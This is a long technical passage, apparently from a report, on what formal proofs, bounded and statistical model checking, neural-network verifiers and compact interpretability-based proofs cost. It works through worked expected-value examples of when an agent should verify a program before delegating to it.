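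Lemmas often mention definitions that play no part in the proof, so Matichuk and colleagues also used an idealised size, which leaves out any definition whose contents the proof doesn't need. This measure had a considerably stronger relationship with proof size. For JinjaThreads, a formal treatment of a dialect of Java, a quadratic curve explained 35% of the variation in proof size with the raw measure and 71% with the idealised one. The idealised size is known for certain only once the proof exists, but Klein and colleagues argue that a proof engineer can approximate it beforehand by striking out definitions that obviously don't matter.

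Blanchette and colleagues tried the same analysis on the entire archive, which held 215 articles in April 2015. For about half of them, the curve explained less than 50% of the variation or there were too few lemmas to fit one. It explained more than 70% for only about 50 articles. These were mostly about software verification, which is encouraging for estimating the cost of verifying a system. But even among them, the coefficient on the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, so two statements of the same size could need proofs that differ in length by a factor of about 300.

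*Benchmarking Crimes* gives the sizes of several complete systems in thousands of lines. CertiKOS is another verified kernel, SeKVM is a verified hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one machine), and Ironclad is a set of secure applications. The last column divides the proof size by the square of the specification size, in the same units.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof ÷ specification² |
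|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

By the usual ratio, seL4 has the most laborious proof of the four. Relative to the size of its specification, which is much larger than the others, it needed slightly less proof than SeKVM and about a seventh as much as CertiKOS. Ironclad has the lowest figure, as one would expect, because its developers used an automated prover while the other teams wrote their proofs by hand. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, and Matichuk and colleagues used a measure other than lines of specification.

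### Splitting a statement into parts

If proof size grows with the square of statement size, an agent can save a great deal by dividing a large statement. Suppose a statement of size S needs a proof of kS² lines. Ten independent statements of size S/10 need

10 × k(S/10)² = kS²/10

lines in total, a tenth as much.

To get the full saving, each part must concern a different piece of the system and require no knowledge of the others. Splitting "the program sorts its input" into three clauses does not divide the size by three, because each clause still mentions the program and so brings in all of its definitions. If the ten parts share enough definitions that each has size 0.15S, the total falls to 0.225kS², a saving of about 4.4-fold. The agent must also prove that the parts together imply the original statement.

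The saving shrinks further for small statements, because the fitted curves are not pure squares. For JinjaThreads, Blanchette and colleagues obtained

lines of proof ≈ 0.12x² + 16.48x + 283

where x is the idealised size. By this formula, a statement of size 500 needs about 38,500 lines and ten of size 50 need about 14,100 between them, a saving of 2.7 times. A statement of size 100 needs about 3,100 lines, while ten of size 10 need about 4,600. Splitting that one would make the proof longer.

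Some systems can't be split into parts and verified separately. microkerneldude doubts that a modular design would have made seL4 less work to verify, since nearly everything in the kernel is connected to everything else. The breakdown of effort supports this. In the larger of the two proofs, 80% of the work went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation. The proof must show that every kernel operation preserves each new invariant, even operations unrelated to the reason for adding it.

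### From lines to a price

Effort grows roughly in proportion to lines of proof. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found strong linear relationships between the two across nine projects connected with seL4, both for whole projects and for individual people. seL4's 165,000 lines took 11 person-years, or 15,000 lines per person-year. Combined with the quadratic result, the linear relationship suggests that effort also grows with the square of the statement's size. However, Klein and colleagues caution that the studies measured somewhat different things and do not yet provide a predictive model.

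Because the coefficients vary so much, an agent should not borrow one from a different kind of project. It can estimate its own by first proving something small about the same system. If a trial statement of size 50 takes 2,000 lines, a statement of size 150 should take up to nine times as many, or 18,000 lines, which is 1.2 person-years at seL4's rate. The agent needs to refine that estimate only if doing so could change whether the proof would take more effort than it is willing to spend.

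Even a well-calibrated forecast will tend to be too low, because the data come from finished proofs. Klein and colleagues' history of the field describes several unfinished ones. A project at UCLA in the 1970s spent 5 person-years and completed 90% of its specification but only 20% of its implementation proofs. Another group set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor but eventually settled for demonstrating its techniques on a small, idealised hypervisor.

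An unfinished proof is worth much less than a half-finished series of tests ("95% proof: no such thing", in the 2015 slides). Suppose a proof attempt costs 3 and has a 60% chance of settling whether the program has the property, and the agent learns nothing if it gives up. At 95% confidence, a certain answer is worth 4.5, so the attempt is worth 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7. The agent should not begin, although an attempt that was certain to succeed would be worth the cost.

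### Repairing a proof after a change

The forecast also has to include the effort of repairing the proof for as long as the agent relies on the system. The seL4 team could not give a general formula for this effort but reported several cases.

| Change to seL4 | Effort to make it | Effort to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | under a quarter of a person-month |
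| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities (single-use permissions to answer a message) | not given; under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The number of changed lines is a poor predictor of the effort needed to re-verify a kernel. Adding reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took 17% as much effort as the original proof because the kernel now created and deleted permissions in the middle of other operations. Several invariants no longer held, and the team had to find new ones and prove them for the entire kernel. A change that doesn't affect the kernel's visible behaviour takes little effort to re-verify, so an agent that relies on somebody else's software should ask what kind of updates to expect.

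How often the program is updated also matters. Suppose the agent delegates to the same program repeatedly and would not notice a violation until much later. A proof would avoid an expected loss of 4.5 per delegation, so a proof that costs 100 is worthwhile after 23 delegations. If an update arrives after every ten delegations and returns the agent to 95% confidence, the agent should repair the proof only if each repair costs less than 45.

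Once code is verified, developers no longer have to change it to fix implementation bugs. The team found 144 defects in the C code while proving that it matched the design, after testing and use in student projects had found 16.

### Proofs written by machines

All the figures so far come from people writing proofs by hand or guiding older automated provers. In April 2025, microkerneldude wrote that automated proof of anything as complex as seL4 had "a snowball's chance in hell" of arriving soon. That prediction was about solvers that search for a proof without human guidance, which still struggle with complicated specifications. Language models avoid much of that limitation because they can write proofs for the same proof assistants that people use. Donaldson describes the best models of late 2025 as a step change, and with their help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof assistant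 he had never used before.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's verification of xv6, which took 102 days, is the clearest sign that proofs now take much less human labour. Even if both researchers had worked on nothing else, they would have spent about 0.56 person-years in total, a twentieth of what the two seL4 proofs took. This comparison overstates the saving, since xv6 is a teaching system and the main theorem covers only what appears on the console. It also leaves out the cost of running the AI models. Still, an agent that used seL4's rate of 15,000 lines per person-year to estimate the human labour for a proof today would probably arrive at far too high a figure.

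If each attempt at a proof costs c and independently succeeds with probability q, the average cost of a proof is c/q. The best prover tested by Yang and colleagues proved 50 of 164 specifications, which suggests an average cost of about 3.3c per completed proof, including the cost of the failures. This average does not estimate the cost of proving the other 114 specifications, some of which the prover may never prove, however many attempts it makes.

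A large verification is complete only when every lemma is proved. If a model proves 95% of 1,000 lemmas, 50 remain, and the total effort may depend almost entirely on them. The agent should start with the lemmas it considers hardest, because a failure there can stop the project before it has spent effort on the easy ones.

The definition of verification burden still applies to machine-written proofs, which make the burden easier to measure. A researcher can fix the model and the tools, count the tokens spent on writing a program and on proving it, and repeat the experiment on many programs. Measurements in person-years could not be controlled this way, because the people differed as much as the programs did.

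### The cost of saying what to prove

Writing the specifications took the seL4 team 7 person-months, about 3% of its proof effort, but Yang and colleagues think that specifications often take more effort than proofs. Both can be true for programs of different sizes, since a short function needs only a short proof. The seL4 figure also understates the effort spent on specifications, because the team counted corrections made during the proof as proof effort. The first proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed design, and about half of them corrected errors.

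When proofs take less effort, the specification accounts for a larger share of the total work, and a model saves nothing by quickly proving that code meets a wrong specification. Klein and colleagues recommend proving simple, standard properties of a long specification, as they did with integrity and confidentiality. A reader can check a short definition of integrity more reliably than 4,900 lines describing a kernel.

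Any specification of a real system also rests on assumptions about the world. seL4's original proof assumed that the compiler, the processor and 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. The team later spent 2 person-years extending the proof to the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The model still left out the processor's caches and the time that operations take, so the proof does not rule out leaks through timing. In an attack on an unmanned helicopter that ran seL4, testers started with full control of an onboard Linux system but could not get past the kernel. Klein and colleagues treat this as evidence that their assumptions were realistic, not as proof of security.

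Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do the same for an AI system's effects on the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed building AI systems with three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that supplies checkable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the world, and that nobody has models of biology or human society detailed enough to support strong guarantees about the threats that matter most.

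The first half of Dickson's objection also applies to seL4, and it did not make that proof useless. Dalrymple and colleagues claim a guarantee only relative to the model, and they allow bounds on the probability of harm as well as outright proofs. The second half is harder to answer. A model of a processor can be short and nearly right because engineers design the processor to behave as its manual describes, but nobody designed a cell or an economy to match a description. Their proposal looks much more promising for a system that acts through a narrow interface, such as a controller for a machine with known physics, than for one that talks to the public.

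An agent can include this doubt in its calculation. If it is 98% sure that the model behind a proof is accurate, and treats an inaccurate model as a failure, delegating after a successful proof is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8 instead of 10. If it is less than 90% sure, the proof alone cannot justify delegating, however little effort it took.

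## Accepting a weaker guarantee for less work

If a full proof takes more work than it is worth, the agent may still be able to get a partial one. A partial proof might cover only the first steps of a run, apply to a simplified version of the system, or establish a weaker claim, such as 95% accuracy instead of 99.9%. It rules out all exceptions within its limits, while test results only make it more likely that the property holds. The agent has to choose limits that leave the proof informative enough to act on.

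### Limiting the number of steps

Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, covers every possible run of a program up to a fixed number of steps. Here is a program that owns cells 0 to 9 and stores its inputs one after another:

```
i = 0
while input remains:
    cell[i] = next input
    i = i + 1
```

On the eleventh input it writes to cell 10, which belongs to somebody else. To look for such a bug within k passes, the checker makes k copies of the loop body and gives each copy its own variables, so that i0 is the value of i on the first pass, i1 its value on the second, and so on. It then builds a formula that is true only of runs that follow the program and break the property. For k = 3 the formula is

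i0 = 0, i1 = i0 + 1, i2 = i1 + 1, and at least one of i0, i1 and i2 lies outside 0 to 9

An automated solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a run that breaks the property. If it shows that there are none, no input can cause a violation in the first k passes. The solver finds no violation in the faulty program with a bound of 10, but it finds one with a bound of 11. Each extra pass adds a copy of the loop to the formula, and in the worst case the solver's running time grows exponentially with the formula's length.

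A bounded check becomes a full proof if the bound is large enough to reach every state the program can get into. Suppose the programmer repairs the loop so that i goes back to 0 after 9. Then i takes only ten values, so a bound of 10 passes reaches all of them and gives a full proof. For the earlier program with three 32-bit variables, the necessary bound could be near 2^96.

Induction can sometimes complete the proof with a much smaller bound. The checker shows that the property holds for the first k passes, and that whenever it holds for k passes in a row, it also holds on the next. Suppose the agent only needs to know that the repaired program never writes to cell 12. With k = 1 the proof fails, because i = 11 satisfies the property and leads to 12, although the program never reaches 11. With k = 2 it fails because the sequence 10, 11 also leads to 12. With k = 3 it succeeds, because no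 value of i leads to 10.

If neither method works, the agent may be able to enforce the bound itself. It can safely use the faulty program by restarting it after every ten inputs. Airlines had to do something similar in 2015, when the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered them to switch off the power on Boeing 787s periodically. A software counter in the generator controls overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which could leave the aircraft without its main electricity supply. Since 248 days is about 2^31 hundredths of a second, a checker that advanced one hundredth of a second at a time would have needed a bound of about two billion to find the bug.

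The value of a higher bound depends on where the bugs are. Among Pérez-Acle's longest random programs, checking 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones and checking 128 missed none. In the delegation example, an agent that is 95% confident would therefore value the shorter check at 3.15 and the longer one at 4.5. It should check the other 120 steps only if the extra effort amounts to no more than 1.35 on the same scale. However, someone who knows the bound when writing a program can put the violation just beyond it.

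### Checking a simplified system

Abstraction is sound because the simplified system can do everything the real one can. It may also do things the real one can't, which is why some alarms are false.

*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) includes an example that shows where false alarms come from. Two inputs depend on three unknowns, each between −1 and 1:

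a = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂
b = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃

Suppose a program computes 2a − b, and the agent needs the result never to exceed 2.5. The simplest abstraction keeps only the range of each input, 0 to 2 for a and 1 to 3 for b. These ranges allow results from −3 to 3, so the checker raises an alarm. But a and b both depend on the unknown ε₁, so they tend to rise and fall together. Substituting their formulas gives 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which always lies between −2 and 2, so the program is safe.

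The more precise abstraction uses a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving any allowed distance along each of several fixed directions. A zonotope takes more work to store and update than a pair of ranges, but it records what the inputs have in common.

Even zonotopes lose precision when a program chooses between cases. The ReLU function, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. For an input x between −2 and 2, a common relaxation (a simpler, looser version of the exact condition) allows any output between x/2 and x/2 + 1. This range always includes the true output, but when x is −2 it also includes −1, which ReLU can never produce.

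Abstraction can also replace whole functions with contracts, which are short statements of what a function requires and guarantees. *ConVer* (2026) describes a system in which language models write these contracts to help a model checker called ESBMC. On 24 hard programs, ESBMC alone reached a result for 42%, and abstraction with the best of three language models raised this to 62%. On a separate set of 11 programs with recursion and loops, every language model failed on four because verifying them required complicated facts about how several functions interact.

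False alarms do the most harm when people stop investigating them. Suppose an abstraction rejects every bad program and half of the good ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 950 of them good, it rejects all 50 bad programs and 475 good ones, which is more than nine false alarms for each real one. Someone who investigates these alarms may decide to override them all, which leaves the agent no better off than if it had never run the check.

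The abstraction is useful, however, for deciding when to run a better check. An alarm lowers the agent's confidence to 90.5%, barely enough to delegate, and raises the value of a perfect check from 4.5 to 8.6. If a perfect check costs 4 and the abstraction costs almost nothing, running the perfect check on every program gives an average payoff of 5.5. Running it only after an alarm leads to the same decisions but costs an average of 2.1 per program, so the average payoff rises to 7.4.

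### Neural networks

Most neural-network verifiers accept a weaker guarantee because exact answers can take very long to compute. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can break a given property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample only requires running the network, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out takes exponentially long on some networks.

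The reason is that a network can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C) outputs 0 when this clause is true and 1 when it is false. Other neurons can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network can then produce a particular output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast for every ReLU network could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

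Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations. In practice, if the inputs vary only a little, simple bounds show that most neurons cannot switch. An incomplete verifier calculates such bounds and returns "unknown" if they don't settle the question. A complete verifier goes on to split the problem into cases, for example one with an undecided neuron on and one with it off, and calculates tighter bounds for each, so it always reaches an answer given enough time.

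Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far this gets. Eleven teams entered, compared with eight in the previous year according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. These are its results on some of the networks:

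| Network | Parameters | Input values | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

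The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger vision transformer, but some of its questions are easier because they let only a single pixel change. Transformers also use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the transformer benchmark excludes questions that a basic bounding method could settle. Progress on a fixed problem has been fast. The collision-avoidance questions originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished, but three tools now settle all of them within a limit of about two minutes per question.

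Most of the image questions concern local robustness, meaning that no pixel change up to a given size can alter the classification of one particular image. Other questions concern whether a larger input always produces a larger output, or whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. A local robustness proof covers only one image, so an agent that needs a classifier to be right about images in general would have to combine many such proofs with an argument about which images it will encounter.

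One entrant, SuperSimple, uses an incomplete check that takes little computation. It searches for a counterexample, tries two standard bounding methods and then stops, all on a machine without a graphics processor. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. The gap in proofs would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because several benchmarks left out questions that simple bounds could settle. SuperSimple therefore suits an agent inclined to delegate better than one inclined to refuse, which needs a proof before it will delegate.

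More computing time does not always settle a question. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that their developers trained to be easy to verify. With 1,000 seconds allowed for each question, α,β-CROWN still left 2,994 of 60,000 unsettled. Those attempts would take almost 35 days if run one after another. Of two otherwise similar classifiers, the wider one had a proven accuracy of 60.3% under small changes to the image, and the narrower one 66.0%. But the wider one also had more unsettled questions, so its true accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one, and the results don't show which is more robust.

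A verifier is itself a program and may have bugs. In the main track, NeuralSAT returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner returned one. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and subtracts 150 for an incorrect one, so answering raises a tool's expected score only if the answer is more than 93.75% likely to be right. Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 of the vision transformer properties. The organisers accept such a result unless somebody produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find one, so nobody has really tested ACT's result. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

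Building a good verifier now takes much less human work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with an AI coding agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came second, settled 98% as many questions as the winner and gave no incorrect answers.

### Proving a lower number

The agent can also accept a less precise conclusion about the whole system. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation this saves. They trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in their random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models answered correctly on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

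The researchers first worked out how the models do this. Each one gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, and then copies whatever it attends to. They used this explanation to devise 102 strategies for proving a lower limit on a model's accuracy.

Every proof consists of a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this design, so people need to write it only once. The calculation uses the weights of one model to produce a lower bound on that model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in its calculation.

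The brute-force strategy runs the model on every input. It needs about 2^47 operations and certifies the exact accuracy, 0.9992 on average.

The cubic strategy checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. To cover the input 7, 50, 33, 20, it checks inputs that combine 50 and 20 with copies of either 7 or 33. Because the model averages the contributions of the numbers it attends to, it must get the original input right if it gets all of these simpler ones right. This strategy certifies an accuracy of 0.953 with about 2^25 operations. The certified accuracy is lower than the true accuracy partly because the strategy assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

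The sub-cubic strategies also group all the numbers well below the largest one and assume the worst case for the whole group. The best of these strategies certifies 0.70 with about 2^21 operations.

The accuracy an agent needs depends on its payoffs. The payoffs in the delegation example require an accuracy of 0.9. The table keeps the gain from a right answer at 10 and adds two losses, one smaller than in the example and one larger.

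| Cost of a wrong answer | Accuracy needed | Cheapest sufficient proof | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.6 | Sub-cubic | 0.70 | 2^21 (2 million) |
| 90 | 0.9 | Cubic | 0.953 | 2^25 (34 million) |
| 990 | 0.99 | Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 (141 trillion) |

The agent that needs 0.9 should choose the cubic proof, which takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. Brute force would raise its guaranteed average payoff from 5.3 to 9.9, but the agent would delegate either way. The agent that needs 0.99 has to use brute force, while the one that needs 0.6 can use the sub-cubic proof, which takes a sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof. The sub-cubic proof by itself doesn't help the agent that needs 0.9, because it guarantees an average payoff of only −20, even though delegating to the model would in fact yield almost 10.

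These certified accuracies are averages over the 151 models, and an agent does not know what accuracy a proof will certify for the model it is checking until it runs the calculation. It can start with the proof that takes the least computation and stop as soon as the certified accuracy is high enough. Trying the sub-cubic proof before the cubic one adds only a sixteenth to the computation, and trying both before brute force adds almost nothing.

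Brute force is still practical with four numbers, so the savings matter more for larger problems. With ten numbers, brute force would take about 170 billion times as many operations as with four, while the cubic calculation would take about six times as many. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many for brute force. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every input.

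### Why short proofs are loose

A short proof leaves some of the model's behaviour unexplained, so its guarantee has to hold even if the unexplained part does as much damage as possible. Suppose two parts of a model contribute 0 and 10 to a score in one case, and 10 and 0 in the other. The total is always 10, but a proof that bounds each part separately can only guarantee 0, because it adds the lowest values of the two parts, which never occur together.

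Gross and colleagues partly solve this with what they call the mean+diff trick. If the second part depends mostly on something it shares with the first, the proof can add the second part's average for each case to the first part before taking the minimum, then bound only the small variation that remains. In the example, this recovers the full 10, minus that variation. In the experiment, the trick raised certified accuracy from 0.35 to 0.70 with about the same number of operations. Some equally short proofs without such tricks certified only 0.000003.

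Such assumptions become much more damaging when errors pass through several stages. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows why they cancel. If three such stages multiply, the proof has to allow for a result 1,000 times the typical size. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the part of the model that determines what it attends to. A simple approximation of that part's combined effect had a small error, but when they approximated each of its component matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless.

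*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* raises a similar objection to Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much a network can magnify a change in its input. If each of twelve layers can at most double a change, the combined bound allows a 4,096-fold increase, even if no input comes close to that.

A better explanation of the model can help because it leaves less to assume. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same kind, certified accuracy tended to be higher for models that fitted the simplified description more closely. But Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. They suggest that future work might estimate what typically happens instead of bounding the worst case. Those estimates could be much tighter, but an agent that relied on them would give up the guarantee.

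### What later work achieved

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reviews the experiments that followed this one. Researchers have obtained useful bounds for a transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and for models of more general group operations. As in the original experiment, more detailed explanations gave better bounds, so researchers can use the bound to test an explanation. The field needs such a test because two research groups have explained the same kind of model in ways that both looked valid but contradicted each other, as *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes.

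The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that people have had to write them by hand. The figures in the table exclude that work, which for a single model could easily outweigh the savings in computation. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. The method has to account for how the features interact, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty that makes each neuron depend mainly on one feature. When only the top feature for each neuron was kept, these crosscoders retained a significant share of the model's performance, which is encouraging but isn't yet a proof about a large model.

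*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds on single attention layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Computing them took about one second per sample for the first layer. The CROWN method gave tighter bounds than simple ranges on small models, but looser ones on GPT-2. An agent should therefore be careful about choosing a bounding method based on a trial with a small model.

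Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification to a tool for interpreting language models: a simpler network that imitates part of a model and expresses its activity as readable features, such as "pathogen". They studied how far the imitation can drift from the original when somebody rewords the input. They searched for bad cases to find a drift that definitely occurs, and used a verifier to prove a limit that the drift cannot exceed. Both figures rose in the later layers of GPT-2, which shows that the imitation gets worse there and that the higher limit is not just the result of a looser proof. Verifiers cannot yet handle the full model, so each result covers only one layer and a set of internal states constructed for it, which has not been proven to contain everything the earlier layers could produce.

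Training the imitation network to be easier to verify reduced the proven limit on drift by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would survive a rewording. A safety auditor who decides whether to block a request by reading those features could not rely on a guarantee that weak. The guarantee was weak partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to rewording. It changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when the researchers replaced a single word with a synonym.

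## Checking by running the system on samples

An agent that gives up on proof can run the system on a sample of inputs and look for failures. It doesn't need to know how the system works, only how to recognise a failure. If a trial fails, the agent knows the system lacks the property. A passed trial is harder to interpret, because a system with a rare fault will also pass most trials.

### What a run of clean trials shows

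Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability q. It gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. An agent can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below q if a system with a rate of q or more would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time:

e^(−qn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/q ≈ 3/q

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no failures, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. In general, showing that the rate is below q takes about 3/q trials with no failures, or 4.6/q at 99% confidence. An agent that wants to allow for one failure needs about 4.7/q trials at 95% confidence.

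The 95% is how often the procedure would catch a system that fails at rate q. It is not the probability that this system is good, which also depends on what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose that in the delegation example a bad program fails 1% of trials and a good one never fails. After 299 clean trials, an agent that began 95% confident that the program is good is 99.7% confident. An agent that began 10% confident is only 69% confident and should still refuse to delegate.

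### How many trials are worth running

The 3/q rule also ignores what trials cost. Suppose each trial costs 0.01, and the agent will use the program for long enough that a bad one is sure to fail eventually and cause the loss of 90. For the agent that starts at 95%, planning n trials and refusing after any failure is worth

4.5 × (1 − 0.99^n) − 0.01n

The 4.5 is again the expected loss from delegating to a bad program, and the bracketed term is the chance that the trials expose one. The net gain is highest at about 150 trials, where it reaches 2.0. A bad program still has a 22% chance of passing, but more trials would lower the net gain. If the agent ran 299 trials to meet the conventional 95% standard, the net gain would fall to 1.3.

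An agent that starts 70% confident needs 135 clean trials before it will delegate, and if it fixes the number of trials in advance, the best number is about 328. The calculation is easier for the more confident agent because each trial is worth less to it than the one before, so it can judge them one at a time.

The results change a great deal if the bad program fails less often. This table is for the agent that starts at 95%:

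| Failure rate of a bad program | Best number of trials | Chance that a bad program passes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 2% | 4.04 |
| 1% | 150 | 22% | 2.00 |
| 0.5% | 162 | 44% | 0.88 |
| 0.3% | 100 | 74% | 0.17 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

As failures become rarer, the agent at first runs more trials to find them, then fewer, and finally none. The first trial is worth 4.5q and takes 0.01 to run, so it isn't worth running if q is below 0.01/4.5, or about 0.0022. A rare failure still causes a loss of 90 when it happens, but the agent leaves it unchecked because the expected benefit of looking for it is too small to justify a trial.

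Higher stakes lower this threshold, and so does sharing results. If 1,000 agents face the same decision about the same program and pool their results, the first trial is worth 4,500q to the group, so it is worth running even when the failure rate is as low as about two in a million. An agent deciding alone has no reason to count the benefit to the other 999.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

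An agent that fixes the number of trials in advance will sometimes keep going after the answer is clear. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for industrial quality control that avoids this. The tester chooses two acceptable error rates, α for rejecting a good system and β for passing a bad one. After each trial, the tester divides the probability of the results so far if the system is bad by their probability if it is good. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) gives the stopping rule in logarithms. In terms of the ratio itself, the tester rejects the system when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, passes it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise runs another trial. The ratio eventually reaches one of these limits with probability 1.

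Suppose a good system fails 0.1% of trials, a bad one fails 1%, and the test's error rates are both 5%. The test then rejects a system when the likelihood ratio reaches 19 and passes it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by about 0.991, and each failure multiplies it by 10. A system passes if its first 326 trials are clean, and two failures within the first 185 trials reject it. On average, the test takes about 410 trials for a good system and 250 for a bad one. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 628 for similar error rates. No sequential test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average, a result that *SReach* (2014) cites in describing its statistical methods.

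The agent saves little by stopping at the first failure in the delegation example. 95% of programs there are good, and good programs never fail, so they go through the whole series.

Statistical model checking applies these tests to systems whose behaviour is partly random. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, contrast it with numerical methods that compute the exact probability that a run satisfies a property. A statistical checker simulates a finite number of runs, records whether each satisfies the property, and tests a hypothesis about the proportion that do. *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* (2014) credits Younes and Simmons with introducing Wald's test for this purpose, and describes its use on models of cell signalling pathways.

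The number of runs depends on the error rates and on how finely the checker must distinguish good from bad, not on how many states the system has. A program with 2^96 states can need as few runs as one with ten, though each run may take longer. The checker must be able to decide after a finite number of steps whether a run has the property, so the method suits checking that a system responds within a minute, but not that it responds eventually.

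The user must also leave a gap between acceptable and unacceptable probabilities. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) tests whether the probability of satisfying the property is at least θ + δ or at most θ − δ, where θ is the required level and δ is a margin. In the example above, θ is 99.45% and δ is 0.45 percentage points. A system that fails 0.3% of trials falls inside the gap, so the test may accept or reject it. The number of trials needed rises quickly as the gap narrows. Telling a failure rate of 0.9% from one of 1% at the same error rates takes about 50,000 trials on average.

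### Systems that must almost never fail

Aircraft controls and similar systems would need even more testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider systems whose allowed probability of failure is 10^−7 to 10^−9 on missions lasting 1 to 10 hours. By the 3/q rule, the mildest requirement (10^−7 for a one-hour mission) takes 30 million hours of failure-free testing, or about 3,400 years. The strictest takes 3.4 million years. A thousand test rigs running in parallel would still need 3,400 years to test for the strictest requirement, and one failure would put the claim in doubt.

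The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also reject some apparent ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how fast testers have been finding and fixing faults, but Butler and Finelli show that these models also need too much testing. Separate teams can instead write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. But different programmers may make the same mistake on the same difficult input, and to rule that out by experiment, a tester would have to count joint failures, which are too rare to count.

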